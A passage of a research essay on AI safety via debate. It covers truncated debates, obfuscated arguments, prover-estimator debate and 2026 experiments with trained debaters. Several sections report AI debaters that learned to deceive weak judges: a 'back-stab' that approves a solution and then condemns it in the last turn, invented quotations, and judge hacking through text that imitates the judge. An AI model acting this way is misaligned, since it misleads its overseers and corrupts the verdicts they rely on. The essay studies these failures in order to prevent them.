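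For the average case, Kovařík and Carey use features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the answer depend on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. While any feature is hidden, the judge's estimate stays at one half, and either debater can keep it there by revealing nothing relevant. The best answer for both debaters is therefore one half. Since the truth is always 0 or 1, a debate just one round too short to settle the answer has an expected error of one half.

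A debater can also create the shortage of turns. In another of their constructions, one feature represents an unlikely problem and another represents an equally unlikely fix. Revealing the problem drops the judge's estimate to zero until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix consists of k features, the honest debater needs k turns to answer one statement, and a question that would have fitted within the depth limit no longer does. The false answer then wins even though every statement in the debate is true.

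Short debates work much better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each one shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount, regardless of the others, and both sides present their strongest points. The error from stopping early is the difference between the evidence each side has left unused. If each side leads with its best points, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side has too few turns left to change the result. Truncation also does little damage when later points matter less and less. Kovařík and Carey study a case in which each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature has at most half as much influence on the answer as the one before. After 100 rounds, the error is at most about a thousandth of the answer's full range. Truncation can do much more damage when the false claim is a count that is wrong by one entry, because the deciding entry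 may be the last one checked.

They also propose testing for trouble by swapping the debaters' places and checking whether the result changes. In their model, the judge's final estimate can depend on which side speaks last, and the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the estimates under the two orders. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the honest side won 90.4% of six-pixel debates when it moved last and 87.4% when the liar did. When the liar did not have to commit to an answer in advance, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%, so speaking last helped the liar far more when it could still change its answer. A small gap does not show that the error is small. In both of the N + 1 examples, the order makes no difference, but the error is still 1 in one and one half in the other.

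Kovařík and Carey are not much worried about the advantage of speaking last in itself, since debaters can speak in random order or at the same time. Randomizing makes the contest fair between the debaters, but the judge may still reach the wrong verdict whenever the liar goes last. Their results also leave out lies about the features because, they say, an opponent could point out such a lie, and the judge could then test it and penalize the liar. But an opponent has no chance to point out a lie told in the last turn.

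## False claims whose flaw no debater can find

So far Bob has always known which part of Alice's claim was false, and has lost only when the rounds ran out. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may be sure that there is a flaw, but neither can find it with the computing power available. Extra rounds do little for Bob, because he can't tell which part of the argument to challenge.

Barnes and colleagues describe a physics debate at OpenAI in which Barnes played both sides of a question about how far two pipes squirt water. She was confident that without friction the two jets would reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she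 could not find the faulty step.

A debater can also build such an argument on purpose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, splits the numbers below x into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but to name an interval that contains a factor he would have to factor x, which is so hard that RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do it.

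The judge can't reject every long argument that Bob distrusts. True claims may need long arguments too, and a dishonest Bob can always insist that one of them contains a mistake somewhere.

### Spreading an error until it disappears

Barnes and colleagues use a counting problem to show how a liar can hide an error from both sides. The debaters can count exactly over short ranges, but over longer ones they have only a rough estimate that is right on average. They also know the true total for the whole range. Alice claims a total that is too high by k. She estimates the count for each half, finds how far the two estimates fall short of her false total, and adds half of the shortfall to each. She presents the results as exact counts. On average, each is k/2 too high, and Bob's estimate is too rough to tell him which half to attack. He picks one at random, and Alice repeats the trick on that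 half.

Suppose Alice and Bob dispute the number of misprints in a book of 1,024 pages, and Alice's total is 16 too high. If we ignore noise in the estimates and Alice divides her error evenly at each halving, then after four halvings 64 pages remain in dispute and her count for them is one too high. She can't divide an error of one, so her count is wrong for only one half of each later split, and Bob has an even chance of choosing that half. After six more halvings the debate reaches a single page, which anyone can check, but the chance that Alice's count for that page is wrong is only 1 in 64.

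Bob loses half of the remaining errors with each guess, so he will probably find none if the number of splits is much larger than log₂ k, which is 4 here. The trick requires a fairly accurate estimate, since a poor one would itself put large errors into the halves.

### Raising the budget as a test

Buried falsehoods and obfuscated arguments can look the same in a transcript, because in both cases a false claim wins. They respond differently to a larger recursion budget. Suppose the judge has the same acceptance rates as before: 95% for true and 5% for false checkable claims, and 60% and 40% for unresolved ones. Alice halves the range in every round and spreads her 16 errors evenly for as long as she can. Her chances of winning are then:

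| Recursion budget | Bob can tell which half is false | Bob has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 40% | 55% |
| 10 | 5% | 94% |

Ten rounds are enough for Bob to expose Alice if he can find the errors, but if he has to guess, a longer debate helps her because it ends at a smaller claim that is more likely to be true. If the liar's win rate falls as the depth limit rises, that suggests the limit was keeping the lie from being exposed, while a steady or rising win rate suggests obfuscation.

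A steady rate is ambiguous if Alice can stall by splitting off one page at a time, so an experimenter should fix how claims are split before varying the budget. An experimenter who planted the errors can also tell Bob where they are. If Bob then wins, he had been losing because he didn't know where the errors were. If he still loses, he had too few rounds to expose them.

### One round of prover-estimator debate

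In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits claims into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, so an error that neither of them can locate no longer works in Alice's favour.

The debate is about a yes-or-no question and has a fixed depth d. Alice first gives her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. A trusted random process draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. A round then goes as follows.

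1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for each part, which may depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
4. The random process draws true or false for each part, using Bob's probabilities. An agreed rule combines the results into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
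5. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus p, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she receives p minus the verdict, multiplied in the same way. "About right" earns nothing. Bob receives the negative of her reward.
6. Alice picks one part for the next round. Bob's probability for that part becomes the new p, and she begins the round by saying in which direction it is wrong.

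The rewards in these rounds depend on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its parts imply 80%. If Alice said "too low", she earns half the stake on average. She earns nothing just for choosing a part that sounds convincing.

At the last level, the judge decides the claim directly, which replaces the random draw. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its parts. The final check has a stake of 1, and the reward for the original answer is 1/ρ^(d+1). In the misprint example, ρ is 2 and there are ten halvings, so the final check counts 2,048 times as much as the original answer.

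### What honesty earns

In the misprint example, Alice claims the false total, and Bob gives it no chance of being right. He also gives no chance to her counts for the halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths of the book, since all are too high. For smaller ranges, he gives her counts a chance of 1/2, then 3/4, and so on up to 63/64 for a single page. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice earns nothing on average from the consistency tests. If she bets at the last page that 63/64 is too low, she gains 1/64 in 63 cases out of 64 and loses 63/64 in the remaining case, which averages to zero. Under the old rules, the same trick would have won her nearly every debate.

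The soundness guarantee extends this to any strategy Alice might use. For each one, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward below

(Alice's rate of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. The guarantee holds even if Alice splits her claims in ways that make the errors impossible to find. It holds on average over a set of questions, so Bob may still lose on some of them.

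The proof builds Bob's probabilities by starting with even odds and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and it shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. Each correction requires the right answers, so nobody can run this procedure, and the proof establishes that a suitable Bob exists without showing how to train one. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten parts. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) to be useful, so Bob may need far more computation in a deeper debate.

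Completeness guarantees that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, if she knows the answer to every part and can split the question in a stable way. Suppose her total for the misprints is correct, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He denies her the initial reward of 1/2,048, but her count for the last page is certain to be right, so she gains 1/64 there by saying that his probability is "too low".

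This works for other lies as well because the stakes grow at each level. If Bob's probability for the original answer is wrong by ε, he saves ε/ρ^(d+1) at the start. He can hide the error from the consistency test by spreading it over the parts, but each level can dilute it by a factor of at most ρ, and the stake rises by the same factor. By the end he has lost at least ε/ρ^d, which is more than he saved. His best reply to an honest Alice is therefore to be honest too.

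Together, the two guarantees mean that Alice does best by answering nearly all questions correctly, as long as Bob keeps adapting to her strategy. In practice, a trainer would update Bob several times for each update to Alice. The difference between honest and dishonest rewards shrinks by a factor of ρ with each added level, so training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an attempt to train small models this way. The models showed no clear learning, so the attempt could not test whether the rules prevent obfuscation.

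### The stability condition and its correction

A split is stable, in the sense the proofs need, if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the parts cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the whole. If a conclusion requires all n of its steps to be true, ρ is n. For example, suppose ten steps are all true, but Bob claims that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each step a 90% chance of being true but gives the conclusion no chance.

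The 2025 preprint measured the errors in the parts incorrectly. It used conditional probabilities, the chance that a part is true given the answers to earlier parts. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each part is true. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's co-authors, found the mistake in the main theorem and fixed it with this new definition.

A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three parts are, and all three are true. If each part may have at most a 10% chance of being false, whatever Bob answers for the others, the chance that two or more are false is at most 2.8%. But if only the overall chance for each part is limited to 10%, Bob can link his errors by giving each of the three pairs a 5% chance of being false together. Each part belongs to two pairs, so it is false 10% of the time, while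 the whole claim is false 15% of the time. Alice would see only a 10% chance of error in whichever part she chose. The corrected condition allows for this, and ρ here is 1.5.

Under this condition, the protocol saves effort only when ρ is smaller than the number of parts in each split, as when a conclusion rests on a clear majority of many pieces of evidence. In the misprint example, each split has two parts and ρ is also 2, so ρᵈ is 1,024, the number of pages in the book. An opponent who picked halves at random would also need about 1,024 debates to catch a single wrong page.

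Barnes made a similar objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She argued that the protocol did not solve her original examples, and that its stability condition excluded proofs and other arguments in which every step must be right. The corrected condition allows such arguments, but at a value of ρ so high that there is little or nothing to gain. When Alice has no usable stable split, the protocol rejects her argument even if it is true. The July 2026 version suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof-checking program and using debate for questions that rest on noisy evidence.

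No one knows how many of those questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving expected to find such arguments wherever a claim has enough independent support, but doubted that people could reliably tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Barnes thought the honest side in her experiments might have done better by relying more on separate lines of evidence.

Li and colleagues later removed some of the other restrictions, but the factor of ρᵈ remains. Their Bob picks subclaims at random, so he does not have to estimate anything, and the factor of 2^(3q) disappears. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

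### When both debaters know which round is last

Alice and Bob both know d from the start, and the proofs allow them to behave differently in every round, but the guarantees still hold. If Bob lies consistently until the end, knowing when the debate will end doesn't help him, because the judge compares his last probability with the truth at the debate's highest stake.

Alice cannot tell a last-turn falsehood either. At the last level, the judge needs some details of her argument. Under the rules, these come from a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, so she cannot invent a fact to suit the path the debate took. This resembles cross-examination in the 2020 rules, but happens automatically.

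All of this depends on the judge being able to decide whatever claim is left at level d. The proofs go further and define the truth as the judge's decision at that level, so they exclude by assumption any truncation caused by the limit coming too early.

Suppose the misprint debate stops after six halvings, with 16 pages still in dispute, and the judge accepts 40% of false counts for ranges of that length. If Bob correctly gives Alice's false count no chance, she says "too low" and gains 0.4 on average, about fifty times the reward for a correct original answer, which is now 1/128. Bob can protect himself by giving the count a 40% chance, but then he is predicting the judge instead of the truth. To stay consistent, he must also give a 40% chance to her count for every larger range, including the false total. If the judge accepts 60% of true counts, an honest Alice expects 0.6/128 and a lying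 one 0.4/128, so honesty has the same small advantage as in an ordinary truncated debate.

Alice can probably do better than this, because she controls both the split and the path and can steer towards whichever claim the judge is most likely to get wrong. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob can at least steer towards a false part. Charlie Steiner raised a related problem in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. If the judge is systematically biased, its decisions may contradict one another, and Bob must then either disagree with the judge or be inconsistent, both of which Alice can exploit. Irving agreed that systematic errors by the judge could break the protocol and called this a big issue.

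Prover-estimator debate therefore removes the incentive to obfuscate, but not to exploit a limit that cuts the debate short. It also assumes that Alice cannot hide what she knows. A debater who buries a falsehood may know where the flaw is, and Irving wrote in the same comments that Bob must then have abilities similar to Alice's and access to her thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer the debate through arguments that Bob cannot follow.

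The protocol of Li and colleagues is just as vulnerable at the last level. In the earlier example with five levels, a lying Alice may lose only about one debate in a thousand, while an honest Alice should never lose. If the judge wrongly rejects even 5% of true claims at the end, these errors cause far more losses than lying adds, and a trainer would need a very large number of debates to see that lying loses more often.

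## What trained debaters do with the last turn

Two teams reported in 2026 that AI debaters trained with reinforcement learning learned to mislead the judge in the last turn. Their debates had two to four turns and no recursion, so they provide evidence about last-turn falsehoods but hardly any about buried ones.

In most of the experiments, Alice proposes a solution to a problem, Bob argues that it is wrong, and a judge, usually a weaker model, decides whether the solution is correct. Some versions let Alice reply, and one of those then gives Bob a closing statement.

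### Agreeing first and attacking last

The clearest example of a last-turn falsehood comes from a small July 2026 project, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B debated the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged. In the four-turn version, Alice solves the problem, Bob criticises her solution, Alice replies, and Bob speaks last. The two-turn version ends after Bob's first criticism. For comparison, the team also trained Alice without an opponent, either on the judge's verdicts or on the true answers.

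Bob learned to attack solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were correct. In the four-turn version, he also learned to call the solution correct in his first turn and wrong in his last, a strategy the team named the back-stab.

If Bob attacks in the second turn, Alice can answer him in the third. If he agrees with her instead, she has nothing to answer, and his objection comes after her last turn. His behaviour depends on his position in the debate, so in that sense he knows the limit. But he may instead be waiting because a judge may trust a critic who seems fair at first and then changes his mind, which could work even if Alice had another reply. Adding a fifth turn for Alice would help show which explanation is right. If Bob waits only to avoid a reply, he would gain nothing by waiting in the longer debate.

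The judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The decline was slower and less extreme with a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Yet Alice's solutions kept improving throughout. With the Llama judge, her final accuracy in both debate versions was between the results of training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

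Alice's reward is relative, so she can improve even as the verdicts get worse. For each problem, the training procedure runs eight debates and reinforces the solutions that score above average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and Bob's attacks lower these figures to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still tends to beat the average, so training still reinforces it. If Bob wins every debate, all eight solutions score the same and Alice gets no training signal.

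The accuracy comparison is weak evidence because it comes from a single random seed and the team put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for training without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of Alice's improvement may therefore come from learning to work within that limit. The back-stab appears in the transcripts, so the evidence for it is more direct, but that evidence comes from reading them by hand rather than from a count.

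The team blames the attacks on the game's design, which gives Bob nothing to gain by being honest and always gives him the last word. It suggests simultaneous final statements or a penalty for spurious criticism.

### Fabrication with and without a reply

The Google DeepMind experiment was larger and used harder problems. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on questions like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On held-out problems, peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

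After her accuracy peaked, Alice learned, when trained without Bob, to insert text that imitated the judge or a satisfied opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this, and her accuracy fell as the judge accepted more wrong answers. This is judge hacking, or getting a higher score from the judge by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. With Bob present, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The debate figure pools four runs and the judge-only figure three, so this result is better supported than the one from the Qwen project, although the figure for true answers comes from a single run.

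These gains depended on Bob's word limits. Without them, Kenton and colleagues saw Alice's accuracy collapse, as one would expect if nearly all her solutions receive the same low score.

When Bob speaks last, he can adapt his criticism to everything Alice has said, and she cannot reply. Kenton and colleagues attribute his strength mainly to the chance to adapt, but only the lack of a reply makes a last-turn falsehood safer than the same falsehood told earlier. Their two-turn and three-turn debates help separate these advantages, because a rebuttal from Alice lets her answer Bob without removing his chance to adapt.

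With the standard judge and two turns, Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. In one sample debate, Alice correctly found that a problem about logarithms had two answers, 64 and 1/4. Bob declared her wrong and, in the last turn, falsely accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge checked the accusation by working through the algebra, found no contradiction and ruled for Alice.

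The team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. In two-turn debates, where Bob spoke last and Alice could not reply, he now mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely said that she had misread the question, and used bold type and capitals. The judge was easily swayed.

However, the first two turns looked similar when Alice had a rebuttal. Bob still relied on false quotations when she could reply, although these should be easy to expose because the judge can check them against the solution. The lack of a reply therefore cannot be the main reason he fabricates. The fabrications show that a weak judge rewards bluffing, but they are only weak evidence that Bob exploits the end of the debate. The comparison relies on general descriptions of transcripts, so a moderate difference in how often Bob lied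 could have gone unnoticed.

In the three-turn debates, Alice had the last word and turned to bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob, even though the judge's instructions said to ignore who spoke last. Kenton and colleagues describe a change in her tone and do not mention new mathematical falsehoods. In one sample, Bob told the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no mistake in it. Alice truthfully replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and she won.

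The weakened judge's verdicts still tracked the truth better with the rebuttal than without it. The judge also focused more on mathematical detail when it saw a rebuttal, which suggests that the extra turn helped somewhat despite both debaters' behavior.

Bob's honesty may matter little to Alice's training. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed him to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict, and he invented arithmetic errors throughout training. Verdicts became less reliable, but Alice reached roughly the same peak accuracy as she did against an ordinary Bob. Together with the Qwen result, this suggests that last-turn falsehoods can badly damage verdicts before they damage Alice's solutions. This is somewhat reassuring if a developer will use only the solutions, but much less so if the developer also wants to rely on the verdicts, for example to catch bad behaviour after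 training.

Speaking last can be a disadvantage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports 369 judgments by people, who picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In 72 debates in which neither side tried to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. These judges favoured whoever spoke first, so a liar would have done better to open the debate than to close it. An experiment on last-turn falsehoods therefore has to measure how speaking order affects its judge.

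### Choosing the most persuasive reply

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied the value of extra turns without training any model. For each problem, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, and had a judge score the resulting debates. They then simulated training by best-of-N selection, which draws several samples and keeps the one that scores best for the debater who wrote it. The calculation selects the criticism first, so Alice's best solution is the one that holds up best against damaging criticism.

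The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model that answered with a single word. The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made Alice win more often but solve fewer problems. A criticism from Bob reduced this judge hacking on the programming and Lean problems. A rebuttal from Alice further raised accuracy on programming and puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while raising her win rate.

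Last-turn falsehoods could have contributed to the Lean result. The judge had to predict whether a proof would pass the checker without running it, and Alice's instructions forbade her to concede that a proof was wrong. She could therefore end the debate with a confident explanation of a step that doesn't work, and Bob would have no turn left to reply. The team did not test this possibility. It also found that extra thinking time helped more than debate on the Lean problems, which suggests that the difficulty was finding a proof at all.

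By contrast, picking the most persuasive rebuttals instead of typical ones made essentially no difference to accuracy. If effective last-turn lies were common among the samples, selecting for persuasiveness should have picked them out and lowered accuracy. But selection can only pick out behaviour the model already shows occasionally. A strategy like the back-stab, which emerged over many training steps, may be too rare in an untrained model to appear in 20 samples.

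One of the team's examples shows that a false statement in the last turn can support the right verdict. Part of the dispute concerned a walker who starts at the middle of three points in a line and moves at random until it has visited both ends. Alice's formula gives an average of six steps. When Bob failed to find a counterexample, she had a 59% chance of winning. When he said that the true average was four, her chance fell to zero. The average is actually five, because the walker takes one step to reach either end and then four more on average to reach the other. Bob was right that the formula was wrong, but the judge also accepted his false figure. An experimenter who scored only the verdict would miss this falsehood.

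Arcadia Alignment also found no significant benefit from selecting stronger criticisms, so a critic that never improves may be good enough. If so, a trainer could keep Bob fixed, and he would never learn to exploit his last turn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no opponent. Their reinforcement learning put Alice under more pressure than best-of-N selection did, and she may have learned to beat an opponent that could not adapt. Whether a fixed Bob is safe probably depends on how long Alice trains against him.

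### Why burial remains untested

In all of these debates, Bob sees Alice's whole solution and can attack any step immediately, so she cannot hide an error by splitting her claim so that the error takes many rounds to reach. Bob's word limit comes closest to having the same effect, since an error that takes 300 words to explain might survive a 100-word criticism. Kenton and colleagues recognise this risk, but their runs with different word limits reached similar peak accuracy, which gives no sign that tighter limits protected many errors, at least on competition mathematics.

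Guan and Hou did use recursion when they tried to train prover-estimator debaters. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of several thousand words, and Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training hardly changed the prover. The larger models did not clearly learn either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near one half.

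Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through reinforcement learning. The models may also have been too weak to debate these passages. Either way, the experiment doesn't test either exploit, because the debate trees were shallow and contained no planted flaws, and strong commercial models judged the final claims. Guan and Hou assumed that any competent reader could answer even the original questions. If that is right, the judge can decide a large claim as well as a small one, and a prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw.

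An experiment from April 2026 limited the judge's questions rather than the debate. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued about fictional worlds that the judge could not read about, but the judge could ask factual questions of another model that had the text. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the dishonest side won 1.9% of debates if the judge had no questions, 9.4% if it had two and 5.3% if it had five. A weaker judge also did worst with two questions, when the dishonest side won 26.1% of debates, compared with 18.6% with none. Sometimes the model answering the questions wrongly denied a true statement. At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant point and gave it too much weight.

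The debaters could not have adapted to the question budget, because the experimenter generated 318 transcripts first and then had the judge assess the same transcripts under budgets of zero, one, two and five questions. The results show that a little checking can make verdicts worse, but they are not evidence of either exploit. A debater who knew that the judge had only two questions might spread several small lies across its argument, but nobody has tested this.

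### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare debaters who know the limit with debaters who don't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, all debaters know there will be three rounds. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the prompt labels the closing speech as final, so those debaters also know when they are speaking last.

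A suitable experiment would vary both the length of the debate and what the debaters know about it. If the rules let them introduce facts that the judge cannot check, the argument so far predicts that these exploits will pay:

| | Enough rounds to expose the flaw | Too few rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters know the limit | Last-turn falsehoods | Last-turn falsehoods and burial |
| Debaters do not know the limit | Neither | Burial |

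The tasks need planted flaws at a measured depth. The experimenter could start with long files that have false totals, then move on to large programs with planted bugs. A scripted Bob who knows where the flaw is attacks the false part in every round, and the experimenter measures the flaw's depth by counting the rounds until the judge can check what remains. For the earlier file of 1,024 entries, this takes ten rounds if each round splits the remaining entries in half.

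Every debate would have the same one-in-eight chance of ending after each round, and the experimenter would draw its length in advance. Debates would then last eight rounds on average, and about 30% would reach the tenth round. Separate groups of debaters would train under these conditions:

- **Known limit:** the prompt gives the length of the debate and the number of rounds left.
- **Random limit:** the prompt gives only the one-in-eight chance of stopping.
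- **Hidden limit:** the prompt gives no information about length.

All groups must have the same distribution of debate lengths, or a difference between them might come from the number of rounds instead of from what the debaters know. The prompts must also look the same in every round, because a special prompt for the closing turn would reveal that it is the last. Debaters with a hidden limit will learn how long debates tend to last, but they cannot tell which turn is the last, because the chance of stopping is the same after every round.

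The experimenter would measure last-turn falsehoods by comparing the number of new false statements in final turns with the number at the same point in debates that continued. Any excess should appear only in the group that knows the limit. The experimenter would measure burial by recording how evenly Alice splits her claims and how many more rounds the scripted Bob would need when the debate stops. If Alice chooses lopsided splits just as often under a hidden limit, the existence of the limit is enough to encourage burial.

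Some further controls would make the results easier to interpret. In half of the test debates, telling Bob where the flaw is would separate burial from obfuscation. Forcing even splits in some debates would show how much Alice gains from controlling the splits. Letting Alice choose her own answer in some debates would show how often she lies, which can't be measured when she is assigned a false answer.

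The experiment could also be run without new training. The experimenter could stop a trained debater partway through a debate and sample its next turn under two prompts that differ in only one line. In one, the debater would be told that the opponent will reply, and in the other, that the debate ends after this turn. A consistent difference in the rate of false statements would then come from that line. About 200 samples per prompt would usually be enough to detect a rise in that rate from 10% to 20%. This would test last-turn falsehoods but not burial, which takes several rounds.

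The full experiment need not be expensive by the standards of AI research. A four-turn training run in the Qwen project cost about $250, so five runs for each of the three groups would cost $3,750, and perhaps several times more with longer debates. Getting the debaters to split claims competently may be harder. Guan and Hou recommend checking that the judge's rewards are reliable and that subclaims support their parent claims before testing deep trees with hidden flaws. A model that cannot split a claim coherently may leave a flaw unexposed by accident.

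## Rules for splitting claims, closing turns and stopping

Designers can make both exploits harder without simply lengthening the debate. They can stop a debater from keeping a false claim large until the rounds run out, and restrict what it can say when nobody has a turn left to answer.

### Splitting claims evenly

The most direct remedy for burial is a rule that each split must produce parts of roughly equal size. In the count over 1,024 entries, Alice must then halve the disputed range each round, so the debate reaches a single entry after ten rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. With four parts per split, the most the 2020 rules allow, five rounds are enough.

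The parts don't have to be exactly equal. A cap on the largest part also keeps the growth logarithmic, but a loose cap uses up more rounds:

| Largest part allowed | Rounds to reach one entry | Entries in dispute after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 21 | 57 |
| Nine tenths | 49 | 354 |
| No rule | 1,023 | 1,014 |

A trainer who tolerates splits of three to one therefore has to roughly double the recursion budget.

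For computer programs, size can be measured in steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate about a program that runs for T steps. Alice writes down the contents of the program's memory at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step is left. The step counter fixes the midpoint, so Alice cannot choose an uneven split. The judge has to read about log₂ T copies of the memory, which is practical only if the memory is small.

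Ordinary arguments can't be divided into countable steps that would show how large each part of a split is. Suppose Alice claims that a new drug reduced deaths in a hospital, and splits this into two parts: deaths fell after doctors began using the drug, and nothing else explains the fall. The two sentences are about equally long, but the judge can settle the first by looking at a table, while the second might take a hundred rounds. The relevant size is the number of rounds each part would need, which nobody knows until the debate is over. Asking the debaters for estimates doesn't help much, because Alice gains by understating the size of the part that hides her error, and a dishonest Bob gains by exaggerating it so that the judge rejects a fair split.

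A rule could still reject splits that look lopsided. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the agreed check on each split may reject a correct split that is hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. A check for lopsided splits could work the same way, but it would reject some honest arguments. Many true claims depend on one hard point and several easy ones, and an honest Alice would have to find another way to divide them.

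Even a fair midpoint can be hard to describe. Barnes and colleagues considered a computation whose memory is too large to describe in the whole debate, so Alice can describe the halfway point only vaguely. Some readings of her description fit the first half and others fit the second, but none fits both. Whichever half Bob attacks, Alice can say she meant a reading that makes it true, so her false claim survives even though the range in dispute keeps halving.

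### Holding debaters to earlier answers

Alice's trick works because she decides what she meant after hearing the challenge. Cross-examination, as in the primes debate, prevents this because the earlier copy of Alice has to answer without knowing which half Bob will attack.

In one of the OpenAI physics debates, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice with the air inside it or the ice alone. If the copy says the ice alone, the overflow doesn't follow, because overflow depends on the total displacement. If the copy includes the air, the claim about sinking is wrong, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies disagree, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

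Alice has to commit to a definition only when Bob asks for it. Each question and answer can be up to 200 characters long, and the judge sees only the exchange that the questioner picks. But the questioner can ask about ten times and show the most useful answer, so one careless reply may embarrass an honest debater. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium. Each debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, but also from agreeing with its own earlier copies.

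The 2018 digit experiment of Irving and colleagues gives an early measure of what commitment is worth. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and it won only if the judge preferred that digit to the true one. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The honest side won as follows:

| Debate | Liar can switch digits | Liar commits in advance |
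|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar moves last | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 pixels, honest side moves last | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 pixels, average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 pixels, average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helped most in the short debates where the liar moved last. With four pixels, it cut the advantage of moving last from 17 percentage points to 3. The comparison is fair to the liar, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded. But the players were search programs that could change their story but not lie about a pixel, so the result provides little evidence about liars who invent facts.

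Commitment also has to be enforceable. The trained critic approved a solution and then condemned it in its final turn, and the weak judge deferred to the critic even though the earlier approval was in the transcript. A rule could make such a reversal an automatic loss unless Alice had said something new in between, but the critic could then avoid the penalty by staying vague in its first turn, for example by saying it was still checking step 4.

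### What a debater may say last

Competitive debaters have long had to deal with opponents who hold arguments back. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former school debater, recommends borrowing the structure of American policy debate. The two teams give four long speeches between them, called constructives, and then four shorter rebuttals. In high school, a constructive lasts eight minutes and a rebuttal lasts five. Debaters may introduce new arguments only in the constructives. The speaking order reverses when the rebuttals begin, so the affirmative team, which has to prove its case, speaks both first and last. However, it also has to answer two opposing speeches in a row, thirteen minutes of argument, in a single five-minute rebuttal.

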